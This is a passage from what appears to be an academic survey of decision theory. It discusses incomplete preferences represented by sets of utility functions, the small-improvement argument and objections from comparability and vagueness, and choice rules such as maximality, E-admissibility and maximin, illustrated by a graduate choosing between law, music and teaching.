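A and B yield different strict preferences if we change what strict preference means. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) take strict preference as the basic attitude and require every function in the set to give the preferred lottery a strictly higher expected utility. Under this rule, the graduate still prefers the 60/40 lottery to teaching if her set is B, but not if it is A, because the lottery and teaching tie on her second function. Distinct convex sets can still produce the same strict preferences, so Seidenfeld and colleagues represent an agent by the largest such set.

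They also show that the Archimedean axiom, a familiar form of continuity, is too strong for incomplete preferences. The axiom is meant to exclude infinite differences in value. It requires that if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is strictly better than M and another is strictly worse. Suppose an agent has three possible rewards and permits every utility function that assigns 0 to the worst, 1 to the best and any number strictly between them to the middle one. She strictly prefers the best to the middle and the middle to the worst, but no gamble between the best and worst is comparable with the middle reward. For example, a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the best has an expected utility of 0.99, which is higher than the middle reward's utility if that is 0.5 but lower if it is 0.995, and she permits functions of both kinds.

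This agent has no view about where the middle reward falls, but nothing has infinite value for her, and every function she permits is an ordinary one. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore replace the axiom with a condition on limits. Suppose Lₙ ≻ Mₙ for every n, and these lotteries approach L and M. Then, for any lottery K, if M ≻ K, then L ≻ K, and if K ≻ L, then K ≻ M.

Their proof adds a best and a worst reward and then completes the agent's preferences one lottery at a time, rather than using separating hyperplanes. Her existing preferences leave a range of possible utilities for each lottery. The proof picks a suitable number from that range and adds the consequences of that choice to her preferences. Different choices lead to different utility functions, so each function in the set is one coherent way of filling the gaps in her preferences. For lotteries with infinitely many possible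 results, a completed function may give two lotteries equal utility even though she strictly prefers one, and a further condition is needed to ensure that some function respects all her strict preferences.

Evren describes a related difficulty with the two-way theorem. Some functions in a set like A give equal expected utility to lotteries that the agent strictly ranks, so maximising one of these functions can lead her to choose a lottery when she prefers another. Evren's alternative theorem yields a compact set (closed and bounded, when there are finitely many outcomes) in which every function respects all strict preferences. It requires a different continuity condition, which is compatible with that of Dubra and colleagues only if the agent has no strict preferences or no incomparable options. B partly avoids the difficulty, since all its functions respect the graduate's strict preferences,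 but it isn't compact because it doesn't contain all its limits.

### Weaker continuity and infinitely many outcomes

The boat example used a weaker condition, mixture continuity, which applies only as the proportions in a mixture of two fixed lotteries vary. It is easier to defend than a condition on all convergent sequences, and McCarthy and colleagues ask whether it is enough. It is enough if there are countably many outcomes (finitely many, or as many as there are whole numbers), at least for lotteries with finitely many possible results. They found, to their surprise, that it is not enough if there are uncountably many outcomes.

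We can restate their abstract counterexample with prizes. Suppose an agent can keep what she has, move abroad, or win one of uncountably many prizes. For every n and every selection of n prizes, she will give up what she has for a small chance c of moving abroad if she also gets a chance of c/n² of each of the n prizes. The total chance of a prize is c/n, so it can be as small a fraction of c as we like. But she will not give up what she has for a chance of moving abroad with no chance of a prize. Her only other preferences are those that follow from these by transitivity and independence.

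Her preferences satisfy mixture continuity. A mixture of two fixed lotteries involves only finitely many prizes, and if there are n prizes, she accepts the mixture only if their total chance is at least c/n. So no sequence of such mixtures that she accepts can converge to the bare chance of moving abroad.

But no set of utility functions represents these preferences. Suppose some function respects them, with a utility of 0 for what she has and −1 for moving abroad. The utilities of any n prizes must then add up to at least n², or they would not compensate for the move. Since there are uncountably many prizes and each has a finite utility, infinitely many of them must have utilities below some number k. Choose n of these, with n larger than k. Their utilities add up to less than nk, which is less than n², a contradiction. Every function that respects her preferences therefore makes moving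 abroad at least as good as what she has. Unanimity then implies that she would accept the bare chance of moving, but by hypothesis she doesn't.

The argument fails for a countable list of prizes. We can give the prizes utilities of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and any n of these utilities will add up to at least n².

McCarthy and colleagues also give a condition that, together with mixture continuity, guarantees a representation for any number of outcomes. There must be a countable list of the agent's preferences such that, for any other preference, the difference in value between the two options is at most some finite multiple of the difference for a preference on the list. Some preferences that violate this condition still have a representation.

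Dubra and colleagues had asked whether their theorem would hold for lotteries with finitely many possible results over any set of outcomes. Leonetti shows that it does if and only if the set of outcomes is countable. The continuity condition here applies to convergent sequences, which makes it stronger than mixture continuity but still not strong enough for uncountably many outcomes. The original theorem allows a continuum of sums of money because it also treats lotteries over nearly equal sums as close, which makes its continuity condition more demanding. The failure therefore doesn't prevent us from using sets for the graduate's jobs or for ordinary amounts of money. It matters for someone who wants a theory of all conceivable outcomes and has no notion of which are close.

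Leonetti also considers agents whose preferences satisfy reflexivity and independence but may be neither transitive nor continuous. Representing these preferences requires a collection of sets of functions rather than a single set. The agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when each set in the collection contains at least one function that gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. If the collection consists only of set A, the graduate weakly prefers L to M whenever either of her functions gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. This makes her preferences complete but not transitive.

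### Describing an agent by a set

These theorems concern only the pattern of an agent's preferences, not how she arrived at them, so they give no reason to prefer any one of the several psychological interpretations of that pattern. *Revealed Convex Preference* treats the incomplete preferences as the part of a fuller preference that the agent is confident about. Leonetti suggests that she is unsure of her future tastes, and that each function represents a taste she might have. Evren compares an agent described by the two-way theorem to a coalition whose members act only on what they all accept.

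The graduate need not have any utility functions in mind. She might hold just two convictions, that the 60/40 lottery and the 40/60 lottery are each at least as good as teaching, and work out the consequences when someone asks her about another lottery. We could still describe her equally well by set A or set B. For Aryal, the agent's utility is the cone itself, and particular functions are ways of measuring it.

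Someone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms need not calculate expected utilities either, but her preferences determine which utility function describes her, apart from its scale. Because the graduate's preferences between pairs leave open which functions are in her set, we need further evidence to claim, as Levi would, that she has ruled out certain evaluations and still permits others. We could look to evidence such as the principles she has accepted, the way she deliberates, or her choices from larger menus.

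## Arguments that an agent need not have a single utility function, and the objections to them

The representation theorems show that a set of utility functions can describe someone with incomplete preferences. They don't settle whether anyone has such preferences or whether a rational person could. The best-known argument that a rational person could have them uses the example of a small rise in pay.

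### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa used this argument against the completeness axiom in 1974, and Joseph Raz later gave an influential version about value. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, quote a version by Chang in which a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than one as a lawyer, and is still not better with ten dollars more in salary. For the graduate, let law⁺ be the law job with a small signing bonus. The argument is as follows.

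1. She prefers neither law nor music to the other.
2. She prefers law⁺ to law.
3. She does not prefer law⁺ to music.
4. If she were indifferent between law and music, she would prefer law⁺ to music, because she prefers it to law.
5. So she is not indifferent between law and music, and by the first premise she has no preference between them either.

Her two functions produce exactly this pattern. Suppose the bonus adds 0.01 to the utility of law on each.

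| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Law⁺ | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Music | 0 | 1 |

Both functions rank law⁺ above law, but they differ on whether law⁺ ranks above music. On the second function, the bonus closes only a hundredth of the gap between law and music, so music still ranks higher. No single function can reproduce this pattern, because it would have to give law and music the same number to satisfy the first premise, and any number higher than law's would then be higher than music's too.

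The fourth premise relies on transitivity. Someone could deny transitivity and say that the graduate is indifferent between law and music, and also between music and law⁺, although she prefers law⁺ to law. This would save completeness but not the single utility function, because having equal utility is a transitive relation. Appealing to parity doesn't save the single function either, since two careers that are on a par can't have the same utility or different utilities on one scale.

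The second premise is hard to fault, since we can make the bonus large enough for her to want it. So the dispute is mostly about the first and third premises. The main support for these is the difficulty of weighing one good against another. Parfit's example, which Dorr and colleagues also quote, is a pair of painful ordeals, one longer and the other more intense. If one were worse, it would have to be because of a particular way of weighing length against intensity, and nothing seems to single out one way as correct.

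These premises describe what the graduate prefers. The argument counts against completeness as a requirement of rationality only if she is also rational in having these attitudes. Some critics reply that a trader could exploit her through a series of swaps, but whether this is possible depends on how she chooses over time. Apart from that objection, it is hard to say what her mistake is, since she may know all about both careers and have thought carefully. Levi recommends settling disputes about rationality in favour of weaker standards where possible, which would favour her, but he concedes that one can weaken standards until none are left.

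### Preferences she might not know about

The graduate may have a preference without knowing what it is. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, hold that everyone's preferences are complete, including those of irrational people. They think the small-improvement argument seems convincing because we mistake having no known preference for having no preference.

Suppose her real utility function gives law 0.70, law⁺ 0.71 and music 0.74. Then the third premise is true, because she does not prefer law⁺ to music, but the first is false, because she prefers music to law even though she can't tell that she does.

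Improving each job in turn makes this objection harder to defend. Let music⁺ be the music job with the same bonus, and suppose she also reports no preference between music⁺ and law. On any single function, either law is at least as good as music, in which case she prefers law⁺ to music, or music is at least as good as law, in which case she prefers music⁺ to law. So at least one of her reports about the improved jobs must be wrong. Her mistake grows with the bonus. If she still reported no preference when the bonus was a year's salary, she would have to be overlooking a preference worth at least that much to her.

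Another reply, in *Making Sense of Seeming Incomparability*, is that our reluctance to rank Mozart against Michelangelo does not seem to come simply from ignorance about the artists. This is plausible, but it doesn't answer Dorr and colleagues, who suppose that the graduate is ignorant of her own attitudes, not of the careers.

A better reply is to ask what the hidden preference consists in. It could be a disposition to choose music, but she may have none, and Dorr and colleagues themselves reject the view that preferring something is just being disposed to choose it. If her choices, feelings and deliberation all fail to favour music, we need some other reason to believe she prefers it. Dorr and colleagues base theirs on the logic of words like "more" and "better".

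### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

A milder diagnosis is that it is vague whether she prefers law. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that this argument does not distinguish incomparability from a kind of indeterminacy that may arise because "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as" are vague.

Dorr and colleagues explain why the premises would sound true anyway. People sometimes say of a man with thinning hair that he is not bald, but not not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, but they mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, someone who says that law is not better than music may mean only that it is not definitely better, which allows that it is better. Dorr and colleagues add that defenders of incomparability often hedge in this way. Parfit writes that there are "no precise truths" about which ordeal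 is worse, and the economist Amartya Sen writes that we may be unable to decide which of two distributions is more unequal.

Broome went further and argued that a comparison cannot involve both vagueness and incomparability. As the bonus for taking the law job grows, law eventually becomes better than music. If the two were incomparable to begin with, there must be a range of bonuses at which neither is better, and law becomes better at the top of this range. Exactly where this happens seems vague.

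1. Music is not better than law with this bonus.
2. Because the bonus is close to a vague limit, it is not determinately false that law with the bonus is better than music.
3. If one thing is not better than another, and it is not determinately false that the other is better than it, then the other is better. (This is the collapsing principle.)
4. So law with this bonus is better than music.

The same reasoning applies to every bonus close to the limit, so none of them is a borderline case and the limit is exact, which few people would believe. Broome concludes that where a comparison is vague, there is no incomparability.

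Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that the hard cases are vague, but they reject the collapsing principle. The principle has some appeal, since law seems better than music if there is something to be said for law's being better and nothing to be said for music's being better. Their counterexample is a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, at a moment when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. Likewise, the statue is not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not determinately false that these are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are heavier. The statue's weight must then lie strictly between the two, which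 is impossible because the statue includes either the whole crown or none of it.

Without the principle, the limits of incomparability can be vague. But vagueness remains a rival explanation of the graduate's attitudes. Chang argues against it on the grounds that stipulation settles vague cases but not hard comparisons, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Dorr and colleagues imagine a ladder on which law and music jobs alternate. Each law job is better than the law job below it, and likewise for the music jobs, but no job seems better or worse than the one next to it. For any two neighboring jobs, we are inclined to deny that only the higher one is a good career. If we accept all these denials, the top job can be a good career only if the bottom one is. So "good career" must be vague. Choosing a rung at random still wouldn't satisfy anyone who wondered where good careers begin, so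 a case can be vague even when stipulation doesn't satisfy us.

Even if vagueness in the word "prefers" explains the case, it doesn't restore a single utility function in any useful sense. If there is no hidden fact about which precise meaning of the word is correct, then several functions have an equal claim to be the graduate's, one for each acceptable way of making the word precise, and these again form a set. On theories that give vague words exact but unknowable limits, one function is hers, but this is the objection from ignorance again.

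### Arguments from comparative language

Dorr and colleagues begin their positive case with an inference that most people would accept at once: Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The inference seems just as good with "beautiful", "interesting" or a made-up adjective. They think the best explanation is what they call Comparability, the principle that, of any two things that can be assessed for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other.

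An opponent could say that sentences with "as good as" presuppose that the two things are comparable, so the inference is safe whenever the premise makes sense. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting such a sentence after "if", where presuppositions normally survive. "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" still presupposes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" seems acceptable to someone who doubts that the papers are comparable.

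Another of their arguments starts from the observation that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose two music careers differ by ten dollars in salary, and only the better-paid one is good enough to count as good. Then no law career can be incomparable with both, because if the law career is good, it is better than the worse music career, and if it isn't, it is worse than the better one. Yet such law careers are supposed to be easy to find anywhere else on the scale. The same problem arises at the thresholds for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best". Anyone who thinks such careers are incomparable must either accept a strange break in the pattern at each threshold or deny that good careers are better than careers that are not good.

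These arguments are about "better", whereas the graduate's utility functions concern what she prefers. Dorr and colleagues connect the two by claiming that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more. They note that in Finnish the natural way to say that you prefer tea to coffee is to say that you like tea more than coffee. If liking obeys Comparability, everyone's preferences are complete.

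This argument implies more than most decision theorists would accept. "More" is also transitive, so if preferring x to y means liking x more than y, nobody could prefer x to y and y to z without preferring x to z. Yet decision theorists usually treat transitivity as a standard that irrational people violate. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that readers who can't believe that preferences are complete should deny that preferring something means liking it more.

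A defender of sets can answer the argument from language without disputing the logic of ordinary English. Dorr and colleagues allow that people can stipulate exceptions to Comparability, as logicians do when they use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", since in many pairs of propositions neither entails the other. We can likewise stipulate that the graduate prefers one lottery to another when every function she permits favours it, and the grammar of "more" can't show that this relation is complete. She might then like music slightly more than law in the ordinary sense without having ruled out the function on which law is better. The argument counts against describing her attitudes in certain words, but not against the set itself. *Share the Sugar* (2024) doesn't rely on language. It uses lotteries over lives that seem hard to compare to argue that betterness is complete.

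### Levi's argument from inquiry

Levi argues for sets of utility functions without appealing to our reactions to hard choices. Suppose the graduate's father evaluates her options with the first function and her mother with the second, and they want to work out together which evaluation to adopt.

1. They should not begin by assuming that either evaluation is to be rejected.
2. Any single utility function would assume this. The father's function excludes the mother's, and a compromise between them excludes both.
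3. So they need a standpoint from which both functions are permissible.
4. A theory of rationality should not make such a standpoint unavailable.

Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces the last premise to Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, who said that we must not block the path of inquiry. Levi also applies this to conflicting beliefs. Two scientists with rival theories can retreat to what the theories have in common and investigate from there. Levi criticises Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend for suggesting that some theories have no such common ground.

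One objection to the first premise is that the father has no reason to give up a view he is sure of. Levi would largely agree. Following Peirce, he holds that we don't need to justify our settled beliefs to ourselves, and he says that the existence of common ground doesn't imply that anyone is ever justified in moving to it. But the argument requires only that a rational person could occupy that common ground, which standard decision theory rules out.

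The second premise is more doubtful. In *Uncertainty in the Context of Pragmatist Philosophy and Rational Choice Theory*, Helzner (2011) reconstructs Levi's argument about probabilities using an urn of a hundred black and white balls in an unknown ratio. According to Helzner, someone with a precise probability of drawing black has ruled out every ratio but one. But if she thinks that every number of black balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, her probability of drawing black is exactly 0.5, and she hasn't ruled out any ratio.

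If utility functions can't be true, as Levi maintains, the parents can't copy her, because they can't assign probabilities to their functions. They could adopt the average of the two functions, but it makes law and music equally good, which both parents deny. So the second premise is convincing if we accept Levi's view that value judgments lack truth values, but much less so if we don't.

On that view, neither function can be true, so it is unclear what the parents are trying to find out. They could still learn more about the two careers, or discover that one of the evaluations conflicts with a principle they share. Either might lead them to rule out a function, though they might not end up with only one.

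Like Levi's two leaders, the father can suspend judgment for the sake of argument while privately remaining certain that law is better. So the argument doesn't show that his own values are indeterminate. It applies more directly to the graduate, for whom the set is the starting point of an inquiry meant to reduce it.

### Weirich's argument from missing experience

Weirich describes a college graduate who is considering medical school but doesn't know what it would be like to be a physician. The example suggests an argument for imprecise utilities that doesn't involve a disagreement or a small improvement.

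1. A utility represents how strongly someone wants an outcome, all things considered.
2. For some outcomes, she lacks the experience that would give her an attitude definite enough for a single number.
3. Reflection cannot make up for the missing experience.
4. So even an ideal agent may have imprecise utilities, and this is no failure of rationality.

A natural objection to the second premise is that she could estimate how much she would like being a physician by asking some physicians how they like their work, assigning probabilities to how much she would like it, and taking the average. But the physicians can only tell her how much they value the life, and since they chose medicine and stayed, she has to decide how far their answers apply to her. Weirich similarly argues that reflection can't make up for missing evidence, so her probabilities may be imprecise too. A critic could accept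 this but hold that the imprecision is in her beliefs about her future attitudes and that her utilities are precise.

It matters here whether experience reveals what she wanted all along or changes what she wants. If ten years of hospital work make her love medicine, she may have become a different sort of person, and we couldn't infer her earlier utility function from her later one. To the extent that experience forms her desires, she had no precise utility to estimate beforehand.

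Weirich's argument covers fewer cases than the small-improvement argument because it relies on the agent's missing experience. A lawyer who has also played the clarinet professionally knows both lives well, so if she still finds them hard to compare, the reason isn't missing experience.

### How long the indeterminacy lasts

The small-improvement argument concerns a person's preferences at a single time. Suppose the graduate takes the law job, and a year later an orchestra offers her the music job with a bonus. If she now firmly prefers law, she has ruled out the second function. If she is as undecided as before, she chose without resolving the conflict. The argument is equally sound in both cases, so it doesn't support the claim that the indeterminacy is permanent.

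Levi's argument supports having more than one permissible utility function only as a stage in inquiry, though that stage may not end when the agent decides. Levi distinguishes agreement at the beginning of inquiry from agreement at the end, and discusses cases in which people have to act on the initial agreement because there is no time to inquire. In these cases they choose while more than one function is still permissible.

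On Weirich's account, a utility can remain imprecise for as long as the agent lacks the relevant experience. A person who spends forty years in medicine never finds out what forty years in an orchestra would have been like, so the imprecision can be permanent, though only because of how her life happens to go.

The best reason to expect permanent indeterminacy is that it is hard to trade one good against another. If there is no correct rate of exchange between security and creative work, the agent can't discover one through inquiry or experience. She could still adopt a rate, but nothing would require her to. Dorr and colleagues answer that a single correct weighting is no harder to believe in than a single cent of pay that separates good careers from the rest. This shows that we can't dismiss such a weighting as absurd, but gives no reason to think that there is one.

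### The sharp edges of the set

A common complaint about sets is that they replace one false precision with another. The graduate's two functions imply that she prefers a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of law and a 40 per cent chance of music to the teaching job. If the chance of law rises to 60.1 per cent, the lottery's expected utility on the second function falls to 0.399, just below teaching's 0.4, and her preference disappears. No real person's preferences have a limit this exact. The set gives her an exact limit at each end of a range, in place of the one implausibly exact point of indifference that a single function gave her.

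One reply is that the limits of the set are vague. Some functions can be clearly permissible while others are borderline, just as "bald" has clear cases but no exact limits. The collapsing principle implies that incomparability has exact limits, which would rule out this reply, but the bronze statue example gives us good reason to reject the principle. The drawback of the reply is that a set with exact membership then only approximates the graduate's values.

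The set may still be a much better approximation than a single function. Suppose that she clearly prefers the lottery to teaching when the chance of law is between 42 and 58 per cent, that she clearly has no preference when it is below 38 or above 62, and that the cases in between are borderline. The average of her two functions ranks every such lottery above teaching, so it gives her a preference she clearly lacks across 76 per cent of the scale. The set can misrepresent her preferences only in the two borderline bands, which make up 8 per cent of the scale.

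Weirich's distinction between an attitude and its numerical representation supports treating the edges this way. We needn't suppose that anything in her mind changes at exactly 60 per cent, and if we don't, we shouldn't rely on the exact figure when we judge her choices. If a choice is permissible on the set as we drew it but impermissible on one with slightly different edges, the theory hasn't settled whether she may make it.

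On Levi's account, some of the edges can be exact because they record what the agent has ruled out. Jones's duty to repay Smith excludes every function that ranks not paying above paying, and that exclusion is exact. The graduate's edges could be exact for a similar reason. She may have considered the 60/40 lottery and decided that it is at least as good as teaching, without ever considering 60.1 per cent. The edge then marks how far her convictions go, and a new conviction would move it. But most people's commitments are looser. Someone who has resolved only that security should matter "a good deal" has ruled out some functions without settling exactly which.

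## How to choose when permissible utility functions disagree

If every permissible function ranks the same option highest, the graduate should choose it. But her first function ranks law highest and her second ranks music highest, so she can't choose a job just by maximising expected utility. Decision theorists have extended expected utility maximisation to sets of functions in several ways. Each rule below reduces to ordinary expected utility theory when the set has only one member. Under all of them, she should reject an option if another available option has a higher expected utility on every permissible function, but only some of them permit her to become a teacher.

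### Three rules

Sen (2017), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an alternative optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. If the graduate can't compare law with music, neither is optimal, but both may be maximal. The first rule below builds on this idea.

- Maximality: she may choose any option unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility on every permissible function. Sen and the statistician Peter Walley defend this rule.
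- E-admissibility: she may choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility of all those available, perhaps jointly with others, on at least one permissible function. This is Levi's rule.
- Maximin: she finds the lowest expected utility that each option has on any permissible function, and chooses an option for which this minimum is highest. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a rule of this kind for sets of probabilities.

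In the first version of her choice, law has utilities of 1 and 0 on the two functions, music has 0 and 1, and teaching has 0.4 on both. Maximality permits all three jobs, because teaching beats law on the second function and music on the first. E-admissibility forbids teaching because it comes second on both functions. Maximin requires teaching because its lowest utility is 0.4, while the lowest for each of the other jobs is 0. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues get the same three verdicts in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Their example uses the same numbers, but the agent in it is unsure which of two states of the world is actual.

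Permitting the weighted averages of the two functions as well doesn't make teaching E-admissible in this version. If the first function has weight w, law is worth w, music is worth 1 − w, and teaching is always worth 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the other jobs is always worth more than teaching. In the second version, where teaching is worth 0.6 on both functions, it is best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. All three jobs are then E-admissible if she permits the averages, but teaching is still forbidden if she permits only the two original functions.

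### How good teaching has to be

More generally, suppose teaching is worth x on the first function and y on the second, both between 0 and 1. If she permits every weighted average of the two functions, teaching is E-admissible exactly when x + y is at least 1.

At equal weights, law and music are each worth 0.5 and teaching is worth (x + y)/2. So if x + y is at least 1, teaching is best or joint best at equal weights. It remains to show that if x + y is less than 1, no other weights would put it first. Suppose w is more than one half but less than 1. To match law, teaching needs

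wx + (1 − w)y ≥ w, which is the same as (1 − w)y ≥ w(1 − x).

Since w is larger than 1 − w, this is possible only if y ≥ 1 − x, that is, x + y ≥ 1. If w is 1, teaching can match law only if x is 1. The same reasoning covers weights below one half, with music in place of law.

When each function runs from 0 to 1, law and music tie at equal weights. Rescaling a function would change the weights at which they tie but leave the result unchanged, so equal weights have no special moral importance here.

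The next table compares the rules when teaching has the same utility on both functions.

| Utility of teaching | Maximality | E-admissibility, two functions only | E-admissibility, all averages | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Requires |
| 0.4 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Requires |
| 0.6 | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Requires |
| 0.99 | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Requires |

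Only the fourth column depends on how good teaching is. If teaching has a utility of 0.01, it is barely better than the worst job on each function, yet maximality permits it and maximin requires it. If it has a utility of 0.99, it is almost as good as law on the first function and almost as good as music on the second, yet E-admissibility forbids it if she permits only those two functions. That seems too strict, which gives anyone who accepts E-admissibility a reason to permit the averages of the two functions as well.

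Levi draws the same lesson from the two leaders who disagree about a war. They may choose a phased withdrawal if it is second best (at least halfway from the worst option to the best for both of them), but not if it is second worst (less than halfway for both). Levi adds that, given convexity, the middle option is forbidden if and only if it is second worst. This is not quite right, because the leaders might place it on opposite sides of the halfway point. Suppose it is worth 0.8 to one leader and 0.1 to the other, on a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. It isn't second worst, but it is still forbidden, because the two values sum to less than 1 and so no weighted average of the leaders' utility functions ranks it first. At 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is more than 1 and the option is E-admissible.

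### Whether she must permit the averages

Levi holds that a rational agent's set of permissible utility functions must be convex, so anyone who permits two functions must also permit their weighted averages. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish accept E-admissibility but reject this requirement. The graduate's preferences between pairs of lotteries can't settle the dispute, because they are the same whether or not she permits the averages.

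Besides the appeal of the second-best test, Levi has an argument from shared preferences. Whenever both original functions rank one lottery above another, every average of them does too. So none of the leaders' shared preferences rules out an average, and Levi concludes that leaders looking for common ground should permit it. Levi also says that convexity requires an open mind, since it prevents people from ruling out compromises before inquiring into them.

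But two functions can agree on more than comparisons between pairs. In the second version of the graduate's choice, both functions imply that teaching is not the best of the three jobs, but their equal-weight average implies that it is. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which losing such a shared judgement looks like a mistake.

A patient may have an allergy, and two treatments are available. The first works only if the patient doesn't have the allergy, and the second works only if the patient does. A third option is to give the first treatment if the day is cloudy and the second if it is sunny, which lowers utility by 0.01. One expert puts the chance of an allergy at 40 per cent and the chance of sun at 20 per cent. The other puts them at 60 and 80 per cent. Both think the weather is unrelated to the allergy. If success has utility 1 and failure 0, the expected utilities are as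 follows.

| | First expert | Second expert | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second treatment | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would let the weather decide, but someone who used the average of their probabilities should. Both experts deny that the allergy is correlated with the weather, yet on the averaged probabilities the chance of an allergy is 50 per cent overall and 56 per cent on a sunny day. Someone who has to permit the average therefore has to permit paying to consult the weather about an allergy.

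This is also a second-best case by Levi's definition, since 0.55 is three quarters of the way from each expert's worst option to the best. So the feature of convexity that Levi finds attractive causes the trouble here. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that the verdict changes if the doctor can first pay to learn the weather and then choose a treatment. They would forbid paying, and they believe that Levi would too. If so, Levi permits the plan as a whole but forbids its first step.

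The example is about probabilities, and its force comes from a judgement about evidence that both experts have made. The graduate may not have made any comparable judgement. If she is torn between security and creative work and has not considered how to balance them, she has not ruled out any balance, and Levi's appeal to an open mind is persuasive. But she may have thought about the compromises and concluded that a life of half-measures would be a failure on any standard she accepts. It is hard to see why that would be irrational. Convexity therefore seems more plausible as a condition on where inquiry starts than as one on every rational set of values. (The argument from shared preferences faces a further difficulty, which Levi acknowledges, when people disagree about probabilities and utilities at once.)

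### Pairs and larger menus

In the first version, E-admissibility lets the graduate choose teaching when the only other option is law, or when it is music, but forbids teaching when all three jobs are on offer. This looks inconsistent to some theorists. They have several conditions in mind, three of which matter most here.

- Alpha: if an option is permissible on a menu, it remains permissible when other options are removed.
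- Beta: if two options are both permissible on a menu, then on any larger menu either both are permissible or neither is.
- Gamma: if an option is permissible on each of two menus, it is permissible on the menu that combines them.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| E-admissibility | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks |
| Maximin | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| E-admissibility, with maximin as a tie-breaker | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

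The small signing bonus shows why maximality and E-admissibility violate beta. The graduate may choose either law or music when these are the only jobs on offer. If the law firm also offers the same job with a bonus, she may no longer choose law without the bonus, but she may still choose music. We should expect this from someone who can't compare law with music. As Helzner explains, alpha and beta together characterise an agent who always chooses the best option from a complete ranking, so they are not neutral tests of whether a ranking has to be complete.

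Gamma is more controversial. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, finds it intuitive and counts it against E-admissibility that the rule violates Gamma. Someone who would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, should be willing to choose steak when all three are available. Bradley prefers maximality, but only as a minimum standard that may permit some options a reasonable person would reject.

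The graduate can explain why her case differs from the steak case. She may choose teaching over law because the second function ranks it higher, and over music because the first does, but neither function ranks it above both. If a rule satisfies alpha and gamma, what it permits from any menu is determined by what it permits from pairs, so a rule that takes account of anything else must violate one of them. Pairwise choices do omit something, because she can't rank any two of the jobs in either version of her choice. Maximality therefore treats the two versions alike, although teaching is much better in the second. Levi regards this insensitivity as the main defect of maximality.

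Maximality forbids an option if a single alternative is better on every permissible utility function. E-admissibility forbids it if each function ranks some alternative higher, even if the alternative varies between functions. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, describe this as a difference between local and global comparisons. A graduate who takes teaching in the first version can answer both "why not law?" and "why not music?", since she prefers neither to teaching. But teaching is not best on any of her permissible utility functions.

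Levi thinks that she may choose an option only if some permissible evaluation makes it best, just as we should judge a proposition true only if we haven't ruled it out. The comparison is looser than it seems, because Levi denies that evaluations are possibly true. The case in which teaching is valued at 0.01 is a better argument. It is hard to believe that she may choose a job that is nearly worthless by both her standards when each standard ranks one of the available jobs far higher.

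E-admissibility can be too permissive as well. In one of Bradley's examples, a coin has an unknown bias and the agent permits every probability of heads from 0 to 1. She can bet £1 on the next toss landing heads, or bet £1 on heads ten times in a row and receive a tiny extra payment whatever happens. The second bet is best if heads has probability 0, so both rules permit it, even though it looks foolish. E-admissibility can also permit an option that ties for best on one function even when another option is at least as good on every function and better on some. Bradley suggests removing such options first.

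### What her choices reveal

Because E-admissibility violates gamma, we can learn more about the graduate's values from her choices from larger menus than from her preferences between pairs. In the second version, she may choose teaching from the three jobs if she permits the averages of her two functions, but not if she permits only the functions themselves.

We can also test whether she permits a particular average. Suppose we offer her law, music and a coin toss between them. The expected utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of the two jobs, so it can tie for best only on a function that rates them equally. Setting aside functions that rate all outcomes the same, she may choose the toss only if she permits the equal-weight average. In the second version, we could offer her law, teaching and a coin toss between them. She may choose this toss only if she permits the average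 that gives the first function 60 per cent of the weight, on which both jobs have utility 0.6. We can test every other average by using other pairs of lotteries.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for probabilities. If there are n possible states of the world, then for each probability function they construct a menu of n + 1 options, all of which are admissible if and only if the agent permits that function. Any two different sets of probabilities, convex or not, therefore make different options admissible on some finite menu. Under maximality, by contrast, adding all the averages of the graduate's two functions never changes which options are admissible on any menu.

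To use these tests, we would need to know which options she regards as permissible, and watching her choose doesn't tell us this directly. If she takes law, we learn that she had not ruled it out, but not whether she would also have been willing to toss the coin. We would have to ask her, or watch many similar choices and assume that her values stayed the same.

### Tossing a coin

Walley has a reply to the complaint that maximality permits teaching in the first version. Both functions rank a coin toss between law and music above teaching, so teaching is not maximal if the graduate can choose that toss.

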